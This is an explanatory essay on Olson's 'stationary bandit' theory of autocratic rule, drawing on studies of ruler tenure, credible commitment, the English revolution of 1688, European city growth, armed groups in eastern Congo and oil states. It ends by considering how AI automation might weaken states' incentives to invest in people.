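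Some modern evidence supports this. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies, and finds that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies. It attributes this to dynastic succession and to certainty about who will belong to the future elite. Officials who expect to keep their positions under the next king have less reason to take what they can under the current one. But several present-day monarchies have large oil revenues, so succession may not explain the whole difference.

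A ruling party can lengthen a ruler's time horizon without a royal family. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Mexico under the PRI, which dominated the country for much of the twentieth century. Each president served a single six-year term, but the party's leaders expected to rule for much longer. Such a party can also promise a deposed leader a comfortable retirement, so he has less reason to loot the country before he leaves.

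These arrangements have not made autocracies dependable over the long run. Olson says history has no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts. He accepts that a poor country can grow extraordinarily fast under a strong dictator with good economic policies, but thinks such growth lasts for only one or two reigns.

### Do long reigns help?

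If horizons matter, property should be safer under autocrats who expect to stay. Nobody can observe what an autocrat expects, so Clague and colleagues, who included Olson, used the number of years he had already ruled. They argue that an autocrat's power depends on his officers expecting one another to obey him, and that this expectation strengthens with time. Coup records from 1948 to 1982 fit this argument. The chance of an attempt fell from 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year to 20 per cent in his second, and was below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

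By the invented figures above, if each period lasts one year, even a new autocrat would tax his country rather than plunder it. But he would seize the orchard, and so would most autocrats who had ruled for a decade.

The researchers measured the security of property and contracts in six ways, including inflation, bankers' ratings of the risk that a government would default, and the share of money that people kept in banks rather than cash. When they followed the same countries over time, five of the six measures improved significantly the longer an autocrat stayed in power, but only one did for elected leaders. In a lasting democracy, courts and other institutions protect property, so it matters much less how long a particular leader expects to stay.

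This pattern might arise because autocrats who protect property survive longer. Several checks gave little support to that explanation, but the most direct one was inconclusive. The researchers tried to isolate differences in tenure that did not result from policy, using the autocrat's age when he took power and the length of his predecessor's rule. These two measures predicted tenure poorly. In this test, the improvement in inflation remained, but the result for bank deposits reversed.

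*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009 and estimated that each additional year a ruler spent in office reduced annual growth in income per person by 0.13 percentage points. After twenty years, the loss would be 2.6 points a year, compared with average growth of about 1.6 per cent in the sample. Long tenure also went with higher inflation and less democratic institutions. The effect on growth was strongest under single-party regimes. It did not appear in oil-producing countries, where rulers depend less on the local economy, or in countries with a long history as states.

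The two studies cover different regions and periods, and one measures growth while the other measures the security of property. These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also looked at inflation and reached opposite conclusions. They also weight the years of a reign differently. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of tenure, so moving from a ruler's first year to his third counts for much more than moving from his tenth to his thirteenth. Papaioannou and van Zanden counted every year equally, and found much the same when they used the square of tenure, which gives the longest reigns the most weight. An autocrat could become more careful with property as he secures his position, then do more damage as he stays on.

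A shrinking horizon might explain the later decline. In their 2012 version, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that an ageing dictator turns from a stationary bandit back into a roving one. Clague and colleagues had played down the effect of age, noting that even an 80-year-old American man can expect to live more than five further years. Five years might be enough to discourage general plunder, but not to protect long-lived assets such as orchards. About 89 per cent of rulers in the African and Near Eastern sample survived each year in office, so a ruler could expect to stay roughly nine years. A ruler facing that risk would gain by seizing any asset that yielded less than 11 per cent of its value in tax each year.

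The 2012 paper offered another explanation, based on bad information. Officials are afraid to bring a dictator bad news, so they flatter him, and because he knows this, he stops trusting them. He removes independent colleagues and relies on relatives, and his economic decisions get worse. *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), the journal version of the study, made this one of its two main explanations. The other was the "winner effect", meaning changes in a dictator's personality. On this account, an old dictator might still gain from protecting property but no longer see this or act on it, much like the late dynasties in *The Muqaddimah*, so a longer horizon would not help his subjects.

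In *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, Olson had earlier argued that instability could make democracies more accountable by upsetting entrenched interests, but after communism fell in Europe, he argued that one stable autocrat was better than competing roving bandits. Rose-Ackerman (2003), in *Was Mancur a Maoist?*, calls this a real inconsistency in his thinking.

Part of the conflict disappears when we consider who gains from stability, because an autocrat, unlike a typical lobby, has an encompassing interest. But an autocrat's generals, relatives and favourites also have narrow interests, and a long reign gives them time to entrench themselves too. The later theory covers how time affects the autocrat's incentives in much more detail than how it affects the incentives of these insiders.

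The results for democracies suggest that subjects need lasting rules more than a lasting ruler. Clague and colleagues found that long-established democracies protected property and contracts best, even though their leaders changed often, while new democracies frequently did badly. Within individual countries, property rights seemed to worsen as a democracy aged. The researchers attributed this largely to Chile, Uruguay and Turkey, where an autocracy replaced an old democracy with insecure property rights, carried out reforms, and then gave way to a new democracy that inherited them. They also acknowledge that lasting democracies accumulate special-interest lobbies, as *The Rise and Decline of Nations* had warned.

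## Can the ruler's promises be believed?

Even a ruler with a long horizon has to convince its subjects, because they cannot see how patient it is. They must decide whether to build a mill or plant an orchard before they learn how the ruler will treat it. Olson argues that a far-sighted autocrat will therefore promise never to confiscate its subjects' wealth. The promise will encourage investment only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that subjects can believe it because the ruler either cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. A ruler with unlimited power has difficulty making such a commitment because it can break any promise.

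### A mill that costs 100

Suppose a merchant can spend 100 on a mill that will bring in 180 before it wears out. The ruler promises to tax the gain of 80 at 40 per cent, which would give the ruler 32 and leave the merchant 48. Both would be better off than if nobody built the mill. But once the merchant has spent his money, the ruler can take the whole 180 instead of 32. A merchant who expects this won't build the mill, and the ruler will collect nothing.

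The prospect of taxing later mills may keep the ruler honest. Suppose merchants build one mill each period as long as the ruler has kept its word, and a single seizure ends all later investment. With a discount factor of δ, an honest ruler's taxes are worth 32/(1 − δ), while seizing is worth 180. Honesty pays when

32/(1 − δ) ≥ 180, or δ ≥ 1 − 32/180 ≈ 0.82.

That corresponds to a risk of losing power below about 18 per cent a period. The reasoning is similar to that behind the tax-or-seize condition for existing property, but here an impatient ruler has nothing to seize, because merchants who understand its position never build.

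A ruler can therefore gain by losing some of its power. At a discount factor of 0.7, taxing a mill every period would be worth about 107 to the ruler, but seizing it would bring 180. The merchants know the ruler would seize the mill, so they don't build it and the ruler gets neither amount. If a court could prevent seizure, the merchants would build and the ruler would collect taxes worth about 107. It would be willing to pay up to that amount for such a court.

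A court can restrain the ruler without making seizure impossible. This ruler gains about 73 more by seizing a mill than by taxing it honestly, so it will keep its word if defying the court would cost it more than 73 in fighting, bribes or lost support. The court must be stronger to restrain a less patient ruler. At a discount factor of 0.5, honest taxes are worth only 64, so defiance would have to cost at least 116.

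Without a court, a ruler may be more believable when it promises a higher tax rate. If it taxed the gain at 60 per cent, it would collect 48 from each mill and would keep its promise at any discount factor above about 0.73. Merchants dealing with a ruler whose discount factor is 0.75 should therefore believe a promise to tax at 60 per cent, but not one to tax at 40 per cent. They would still gain 32 from each mill at 60 per cent, though reliable courts would let the same ruler credibly offer 40 per cent.

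A merchant who pays the 40 per cent tax and escapes seizure ends up with 148, so building is worthwhile on average if the chance of seizure is below about 32 per cent. Less profitable projects can bear less risk. A workshop that costs 100 and brings in 120 would return 112 after the same tax, so an 11 per cent chance of seizure is enough to make building it a loss on average. Under a regular tax of 60 per cent without seizures, the owner would still gain 8. An unpredictable ruler can therefore lose more investment than one that taxes heavily but regularly.

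### A bargain that nobody can enforce

When one merchant breaks a contract with another, the injured merchant can go to court, and the state can enforce the ruling. But no judge can enforce a promise against an autocrat because, as Olson points out, an autocrat can by definition overrule every judge in the country.

The economist Daron Acemoglu builds on this problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). He rejects the idea that rulers and subjects will bargain their way to efficient government whoever holds power, because no outside authority can enforce a bargain on the people who control the state. That idea is a political version of Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain without cost and enforce what they agree will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the legal rights at the start.

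The earlier example of taxes and public spending shows how much both sides might gain from such a bargain. The subjects would keep 168.75 under the government they would choose for themselves, so they could offer the ruler a fixed tribute of 60 a year to govern that way. The tribute would not rise with anyone's earnings, so it would not discourage work. The ruler would have 60 instead of 25, and its subjects would keep 108.75 instead of 50.

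If the ruler keeps its army, it can wait until people have produced the extra income and then take that too. If it disbands the army first, its subjects can stop paying the tribute. Paying the ruler a large sum in advance to give up power does not help, because it can take the money and stay. Both sides may understand this and still keep the old, wasteful arrangement.

Repeated dealings can sometimes give the ruler enough reason to keep the bargain. If it broke the bargain, it could seize the 168.75 once but would then go back to a surplus of 25 a year. By the tax-or-seize formula, it would prefer the yearly tribute if its discount factor were above about 0.76. Acemoglu's argument therefore does not rule out every such bargain. But if the ruler is impatient, or its subjects cannot tell whether it is, both sides can lose a great deal because no one can enforce their agreement.

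*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that tested whether commitment problems have this effect. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more of them than others and even when using them required redistributing political power. The result supports Acemoglu's view that commitment matters. It is less informative about how a real ruler could commit, since players in a laboratory can rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules.

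### What a reputation can do

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways for a ruler to make its promises believable. It can behave responsibly until people come to rely on it, or it can be bound by rules that prevent it from breaking its word. They think rulers have very seldom succeeded through good behaviour alone, largely because they eventually ran short of money and broke their agreements.

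Wars were a common cause. Suppose the ruler in the mill example has a discount factor of 0.9. In peacetime, taxing honestly is worth 320 to the ruler, more than the 180 it could seize. Then an invasion leaves it with only a 40 per cent chance of surviving into the next period. Taxing honestly is now worth 32 plus 40 per cent of 320, which comes to 160, so it seizes the mill. The ruler was sincere in peacetime, but merchants who think a war is likely may refuse to build even then.

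A ruler's concern for its reputation also gives little protection to people it can replace. If another merchant would build next year anyway, even a patient ruler loses nothing later by robbing this one. North and Weingast cite research finding that medieval states mostly honoured their debts but repudiated some when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars, a military religious order, in similar circumstances.

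Lenders who do punish a ruler may also return too soon. At a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler gains 148 by seizing a mill and then loses 32 in every period that merchants stay away. They would have to stay away for seven periods to make the seizure unprofitable. Meanwhile, the ruler could offer any one of them unusually good terms to come back.

Philip II of Spain borrowed from lenders who were better at acting together. He defaulted on his short-term loans four times, in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed the terms of his loans and found that most of his bankers made money, though historians had long treated them as fools or victims. The interest the bankers earned in ordinary years more than covered their losses in the defaults, and many of the same families lent to him for decades.

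In Drelichman and Voth's account, the defaults worked rather like insurance. Philip paid high interest in good years, and in bad years, when war was expensive or silver from the Americas fell short, his lenders accepted less than he owed. Genoese families supplied much of the money through overlapping partnerships, which made it hard for him to cheat one family and borrow from another. After the default of 1575, the families stopped moving money to his army in the Low Countries. Unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp the following year, and in 1577 Philip settled with the bankers.

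His debts reached about 60 per cent of Spain's national income, so an absolute king could borrow on a very large scale even without a court that could rule against him. He needed new loans, and the lenders he had cheated could act together to refuse them. Most of his subjects, such as a farmer whose land he took, could not punish him in this way.

### How England bound its kings

The English kings James I and Charles I also needed to borrow, but they had a worse record of repayment. In 1617 James raised almost £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. A year later he paid the interest, but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628, after his death. Such "forced loans", which the Crown obtained under threat, became more like taxes over time, except that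 they did not need Parliament's consent.

North and Weingast describe several other broken promises from the same period. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Crown also sold monopolies over existing trades, which could ruin people who had already invested in those trades. Those investors fared worse than they would have under a 100 per cent tax on profits, because they lost their original investment too. In 1640, the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt.

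The courts could not restrain the Crown for long, because the king could dismiss judges at will. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke for ruling against him, and Charles dismissed Chief Justice Crew. Parliament could refuse to grant taxes, and often did when the king would not accept limits on his power. But these refusals made the king poorer, so he looked even harder for money he could take without Parliament's consent.

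After the revolution of 1688–89, Parliament made royal promises harder to break by taking exclusive control of new taxes, gaining the right to audit spending, and protecting judges from dismissal by the king. It also gave the new king, William III, enough revenue to fight a major war against France, so he had less need to break his promises and more reason to accept the new arrangement. The Crown's opponents had already removed two kings in forty years, which gave William another reason to keep his promises.

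Lenders also gained some protections. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest, so the king could not decide each year whether to pay. In 1694, the subscribers to a large loan became the Bank of England, which then handled the government's borrowing. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, and the government would find it hard to use even the money it had just borrowed. The Bank also gave lenders a shared interest, whereas some separate lenders might have kept lending to a government that had defaulted on others.

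A ruler can go further and let its creditors' clerks run the customs house and keep what the ruler owes them. To default, the ruler then has to send soldiers to take the customs house, whereas if its own officials ran it, the ruler could simply keep the money. This makes a default more costly and more visible, though a ruler willing to use its soldiers can still do it. The arrangement may also hurt taxpayers. A collector with a two-year contract has little reason to care about trade after the contract ends, and so has reason to squeeze merchants harder than a secure ruler would.

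Parliament might have used its new powers to confiscate property for itself. North and Weingast do not think its members had better motives than the king. But the members represented people with wealth to lose, and Parliament could not have confiscated property alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts could hear the complaints of anyone who lost property. In 1641, Parliament had also abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that could override the ordinary ones. These arrangements best protected the people Parliament represented, and few people could vote.

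In the English settlement, Parliament's leaders imposed limits on a Crown that could no longer resist, so it is not quite an example of a ruler binding itself. An autocrat who issued the same rules by decree could still withdraw them. To make such rules believable, he would have to let judges, creditors or an assembly become strong enough to punish him for breaking them.

### Did lenders believe the new promises?

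North and Weingast tested their argument by looking at government borrowing. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income. By 1697 it owed £16.7 million, about 40 per cent of national income, and by 1720 it owed £54 million. Meanwhile, the interest rate it paid fell from 14 per cent a year on its first long-term loans, in 1693 and early 1694, to 6 to 8 per cent by the end of the decade and 3 per cent in the 1730s.

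Interest rates can roughly measure lenders' distrust. Around 1688, Dutch borrowers paid 4 per cent on long-term loans. If that was the rate for a safe loan, a lender who saw about a 9 per cent chance each year of losing everything would ask for 14 per cent. A rate of 8 per cent implies a chance of less than 4 per cent. North and Weingast argue that a government would normally have to pay a higher rate to borrow far more. Because the English government paid a lower one, they conclude that lenders had come to see it as much safer.

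By contrast, Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, conclude from British data for 1690 to 1790 that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. They found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that events outside Britain drove some of the changes. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well, and until around 1780 it had less debt per person than Holland.

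Other possible explanations for the fall in interest rates considerably weaken North and Weingast's evidence. Their series starts with loans the government raised in the middle of a war, when it would have paid a high rate under almost any constitution. Peace could account for part of the later fall, and so could cheaper credit in Holland.

The evidence on the amount of borrowing is stronger, because no earlier English government had owed anything close to £16.7 million. But lenders may have responded to the new taxes as much as to the new limits on the king, since a government with more revenue can repay more debt whether or not it has become more honest. The two causes are hard to separate, because Parliament would probably not have granted so much revenue to a king it could not control.

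Historians also disagree about how much changed in 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises the critics' case that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that the enforcement of property rights did not improve sharply after it. The paper still defends the idea of a constitutional break, but points to different reforms from the ones North and Weingast emphasised. The later Stuarts had already borrowed substantial sums, but the earlier improvements had not stopped Charles II from suspending repayments in 1672, when he owed more than a million pounds.

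Slow progress would not be surprising if lenders had to learn whether the new rules would last. In 1693, nobody knew whether Parliament would keep paying through a long war, or whether the regime would survive. Each interest payment gave lenders a little more evidence. On this view, the government still needed a reputation for repaying its debts, and the constitution gave it time to earn one by making default less likely in the emergencies when reputation usually fails to prevent it.

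### Cities under princes and merchants

Loan records show only what lenders thought of a government as a borrower. To study whole economies, *Princes and Merchants* (De Long and Shleifer 1993) compared the growth of western European cities between 1050 and 1800. Large cities depended on productive farms and busy trade, so their populations are a rough measure of prosperity in centuries that left few other figures. The researchers divided western Europe into nine regions and the years into five periods, then classified each region in each period as absolutist or not. Under an absolutist prince, the law was whatever he wanted, and his subjects kept their privileges only as long as he allowed.

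After allowing for lasting differences between regions and for trends across Europe, they estimated that a century of absolutist rule left a region with about 178,000 fewer people in cities of more than 30,000. The standard error was about 49,000, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 80,000 and 280,000. A second set of city populations gave an estimate of 149,000. That estimate fell to 89,000 when they excluded royal capitals, some of which grew by taxing the countryside rather than through trade.

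Six regions changed from one type of government to the other. The table shows how fast their large cities grew under each, in thousands of people, after the researchers allowed for Europe-wide trends.

| Region | Without an absolutist prince | Under an absolutist prince |
|---|---|---|
| England | 695 | 41 |
| Northern Italy | 123 | −134 |
| Belgium | 28 | −222 |
| Austria | −20 | −110 |
| Spain | −72 | −103 |
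| France | 124 | 226 |

France is the exception, since its cities grew faster under the Bourbon kings. England influences the overall result most. Leaving it out cuts the estimated harm by almost 30 per cent, though the effect remains statistically significant. The figure for England without an absolutist prince comes entirely from 1650 to 1800, when the country was also beginning to industrialise. De Long and Shleifer acknowledge that their model does not explain why England industrialised first.

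De Long and Shleifer argue that princes often conquered rich regions, which then declined. This is their reply to the objection that prosperity may have helped cities resist princes, so that wealth led to freedom rather than freedom to wealth. Southern Italy was richer than the north in 1050, when a Norman dynasty was taking control of it, but by 1500 the north was far richer. The Low Countries offer a closer comparison, because Spain's Habsburg rulers kept the south and lost the north. Between 1570 and 1620, much of Antwerp's population fled to Amsterdam to escape Spanish taxes and the Inquisition.

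These cases make it less likely that the whole pattern arose because wealth led to freedom, but other causes are still possible. Absolutism spread through southern Europe at about the time Atlantic trade began to favour the north and west, and De Long and Shleifer concede that some of the effects they attribute to princes may be due to this shift. Some of the lost city growth may also have moved to neighbouring regions, as it did from Antwerp to Amsterdam, so adding up the regional losses could overstate the loss to Europe as a whole.

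De Long and Shleifer's explanation relies partly on the idea that merchants and parliaments set lower taxes than princes did. But Marginal Revolution's *European City-States and Economic Growth* (2012) notes that historians have found that cities such as Florence taxed much more heavily than feudal states. Such a city could still prosper if its merchants trusted it to take nothing beyond the tax, because a heavy but regular tax can deter less investment than a lighter one with a risk of seizure. De Long and Shleifer's classification cannot test this directly, because the princes they call absolutist could both raise taxes and confiscate property at will.

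## Does the revenue depend on people's work?

A merchant who might build a mill has some leverage over a revenue-maximising ruler, because the ruler cannot tax a mill that nobody builds, but someone who will never pay much tax has none. Such a ruler values a subject at the tax he will pay from now on, minus the cost of keeping him. If he will cost more than he pays, the ruler has no financial reason to care for him, even if it expects to rule for ever and always keeps its promises.

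### What one subject is worth

Suppose a worker pays 10 a year in tax, and the ruler spends 4 a year on his water, medicine and policing. The ruler gains 6 a year from him, and so wants him alive and well. When the worker is too old to work, he pays nothing and still costs 4, so the ruler would save money by abandoning him.

A child costs money first and pays tax later. Suppose the ruler spends 3 a year on a child for 15 years and then collects a net 6 a year in tax for the next 40. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of the spending is about 32 and that of the revenue about 48, so the ruler pays for the child's upbringing. At 0.9, the values are about 24 and 12, so the ruler doesn't pay. A ruler with a 10 per cent risk of losing power each year may therefore tax adults moderately and still neglect their children.

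The ruler should count only the costs it can avoid. An army that keeps raiders out of a valley costs the same whether or not one old man lives there, so protecting him adds no cost. The ruler should also count the effect on other people's taxes. If the old man's children would work less after seeing him abandoned, and so pay 5 less a year in tax, the ruler gains by spending 4 a year on him, and his safety depends on their work.

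A subject also takes up land that the ruler might use in another way. The farming household in the first example paid 35 sacks of grain a year. If a sheep farmer could pay tax worth 50 sacks a year from the same field, the ruler would gain 15 sacks a year by letting him evict the household, even though the household was as productive as before.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Armed groups in eastern Congo have taxed two minerals, one bulky and the other easy to hide. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) used this difference to study when such groups settle, what they tax and whether people gain. His yearly data begin in 1995 and cover 239 villages and the 411 mining sites connected to them.

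Nobody had kept records of this kind, so surveyors spent a week in each village. They interviewed six to eight households in private, trained local people to assemble a separate history, and compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. Villagers' memories of past prices proved unreliable, so Sánchez de la Sierra used American mineral prices, which Congolese armed groups could hardly affect.

Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it from the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms. In 2000, after Sony announced a games console that used it, buyers rushed to secure supplies. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. Armed groups fought over the ore, and the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Groups then settled at the mines, provided security there and set up roadblocks on the roads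 out to inspect each load and take a share. This happened mainly at mines near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out.

A gold miner typically finds no more than ten grams in a day and can hide or swallow it, so a roadblock raises little revenue. When the price of gold rose sharply, especially after 2006, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their income, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. The groups charged miners for permits to work, taxed village food markets and set up administrations to collect the money. This result appears only in the later, larger study. *Bandits or states?*, Sanchez de la Sierra's earlier note on 140 villages, found no sign that higher gold prices attracted armed groups.

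Taxing people takes more organisation than taxing sacks of ore. In 2017 an armed group called the NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators, and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. To collect a monthly poll tax, it took a census of each village, issued tokens to people who had paid and carried out audits. Its legal system punished theft as well as tax evasion.

Coltan had the opposite effect on village government. When the ore became more valuable, armed groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had run in nearby villages. Sánchez de la Sierra calls this an "administration resource curse" and suggests that the groups moved their limited resources to where they could collect more. *On the origins of the state* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2017) compares the two minerals to the tax systems of England and France. English governments could rely on customs duties from overseas trade, while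 French ones had to tax small inland transactions, so they built a much more elaborate administration.

Four kinds of armed group controlled the villages, and their relations with the villagers differed greatly. The outside groups, such as the FDLR, represented foreign ethnic interests. The army units officially belonged to the Congolese state, but their members ran protection rackets for their own profit.

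| Who controlled the village | Share of cases | Members from the village chief's ethnic group | Cases in which households thought them legitimate | Years in which they ran a tax administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 93% | 75% | 47% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 29% | 20% | 68% |
| Outside group | 37% | 18–19% | 17% | 68% |
| Army unit | 26% | 18–19% | 69% | 16% |

Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by combining households' cattle purchases, the number of weddings (which are expensive where families pay a bride price), and the number of people moving into a village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled a village than when nobody did, and 0.32 higher when an army unit did. It was no higher under outside groups than when nobody was in control.

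Armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper anyway, so he also used the Sun City peace agreement, which made militias and the largest outside group withdraw for reasons unrelated to any one village. He estimated that a militia raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations and found no reliable effect from the outside group. He could not test the army units this way because most of them arrived after the agreement, so the evidence that they helped is weaker.

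These results support Olson's account of why armed men settle. Armed groups came when there was more to tax, settled where they could tax it, and protected what they taxed. But what they protected depended on where their revenue came from, so a group that could support itself from ore guarded the mine and stopped running the village court.

The results on welfare qualify Olson's argument more seriously. Outside groups provided security at the mines about as often as militias did, and taxed regularly, but villagers were no better off for having them. Moselle and Polak had shown that this could happen. Outside groups also carried out 60 per cent of the 931 attacks on villages the survey recorded.

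Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that militias and the army gave some weight to the population's welfare as well as to their own revenue. The table only partly fits this, because the benefits of militia rule came from the regional militias, which few households thought legitimate, while the village militias had no clear effect. He suggests that village militias were too weak to provide much protection, and that outside organisations had created some of them. Villagers may therefore have needed a ruler that was both strong and at least partly on their side. Outside groups may also have expected to leave sooner and so had less reason for restraint.

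### States that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and needs little from its people's work. According to rentier state theories, such a government can keep taxes low and buy support with its oil money, so its people have less reason to demand a say and less power to insist on one. Hobbes's claim that a king's riches come only from his subjects does not hold for such a ruler.

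Oil income alone gives a revenue-maximiser no reason to neglect productive people. Suppose the ruler who spent 25 on public order and collected 50 in tax now receives another 1,000 a year from oil. Spending 25 on public order still brings in 50, and a revenue-maximiser will want that surplus of 25 too. If a ruler with oil does neglect productive people, there must be another cause, such as a shortage of officials like the one that led Congolese groups to abandon their village courts.

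Oil also makes power more valuable, so the ruler is more afraid of losing it. Suppose schools would earn the ruler an extra 3 this year, but educated subjects would be harder to control, raising its risk of losing power from 10 to 11 per cent. Without oil, the ruler has a surplus of 25 a year and staying in power is worth 250, so the extra risk costs it 2.5 and the schools are just worthwhile. With oil, staying in power is worth 10,250, so the same extra risk costs it about 100 and it would rather do without the schools.

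If this reasoning is right, autocracies with oil should be slower to become democracies. Many studies found that they were. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil also differ in other ways. They compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no such effect. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

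Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with this conclusion only for the years before about 1980. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and many governments had large oil revenues for the first time. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing more than $500 worth of oil per person as oil producers, the ratio was five to one.

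They also found that the count of 53 countries can't show whether oil slowed democratisation, because it doesn't compare them with countries without oil. Most of the 53 did become somewhat more democratic, but so did the rest of the world, and countries without oil democratised much more.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because a theory about governments that receive oil money cannot be tested on years when they received little. But their result covers only about a quarter of a century and includes few large producers. Eight of the eleven countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person in 1970 were Arab states, so part of the difference could be due to something else that kept that region autocratic after 1980.

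The studies measure democracy, not how well people live. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In 1971, 159 of every 1,000 children born in Oman died young, but by 2010 only 9 did. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in oil states normally enrich themselves and spend little on welfare unless they fear a revolt, as Oman's did. Fear of revolt may therefore lead an oil ruler to look after its people even when it does not need their taxes.

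### If machines could do the work

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series about artificial intelligence, includes Eibl and Hertog's comparison. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because these people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a company offers good pay because it needs skilled staff. If AI systems and robots could do the same work better and more cheaply, neither would earn anything by investing in people.

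Governments would then depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that supply them with energy, land and chips. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this with Norway, which gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

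Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving human interests. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they cannot run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and it closely resembles instrumental alignment. They think this second influence may be more important, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

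States have needed people as soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. If AI takes over the work, the fighting and the administration, these reasons weaken together. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power, because firms and states adopt AI to avoid being overtaken by rivals that use it.

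Like oil, AI could give a ruler another source of money, but it could also reduce what people's own work is worth. Suppose that competition from machines reduces people's potential income from 40√G, as in the earlier example, to 4√G. The ruler still taxes at one half, but it now collects only √G, so it spends 0.25 on public order instead of 25. People keep 0.5 instead of 50. What they keep falls to a hundredth when their productivity falls to a tenth, because the ruler gets less revenue from protecting them and so spends less on it. The exact ratio depends on the square root in the formula, but a revenue-maximiser would make people's losses worse under any similar formula.

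People would still share in some of what the ruler provided for the machines' owners. If data centres need a territory free of war and theft, everyone who lives there gains from the peace. But clinics, schools and village roads serve particular people, so the ruler could keep the peace without providing them. Machines could also compete with people for land and energy, as the sheep farmer competed with the household. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the economy is rich but people cannot afford necessities because AI systems use the same resources more profitably.

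### Would people stop earning?

All of this depends on human work losing most of its value, which may not happen. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years. ITIF considers that highly unlikely, because workers who lose their jobs to AI are unlikely to leave the labour market for good.

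History offers some support for this view. Kulveit and colleagues report that American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. They respond that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do the complex ones too. The historical record cannot settle this, because it covers only machines that could not do most mental work.

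Modest automation would leave people valuable to the state but could still strain its budget. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than profits. If wages were taxed at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, moving 5 per cent of national income from wages to profits would cost the government 1 per cent of national income.

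In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. The economy grows by 12 per cent and wages rise, but the government's deficit grows by nearly 1 per cent of national income if public services expand as fast as people want. If governments hold services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent. Bastani and colleagues estimate that services could grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent.

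These figures come from a model and are not forecasts. In the model, most people still work and the government could afford to maintain its schools and hospitals. Whether to let those services grow with the economy would be a political decision, and the government would have a financial reason to limit their growth.

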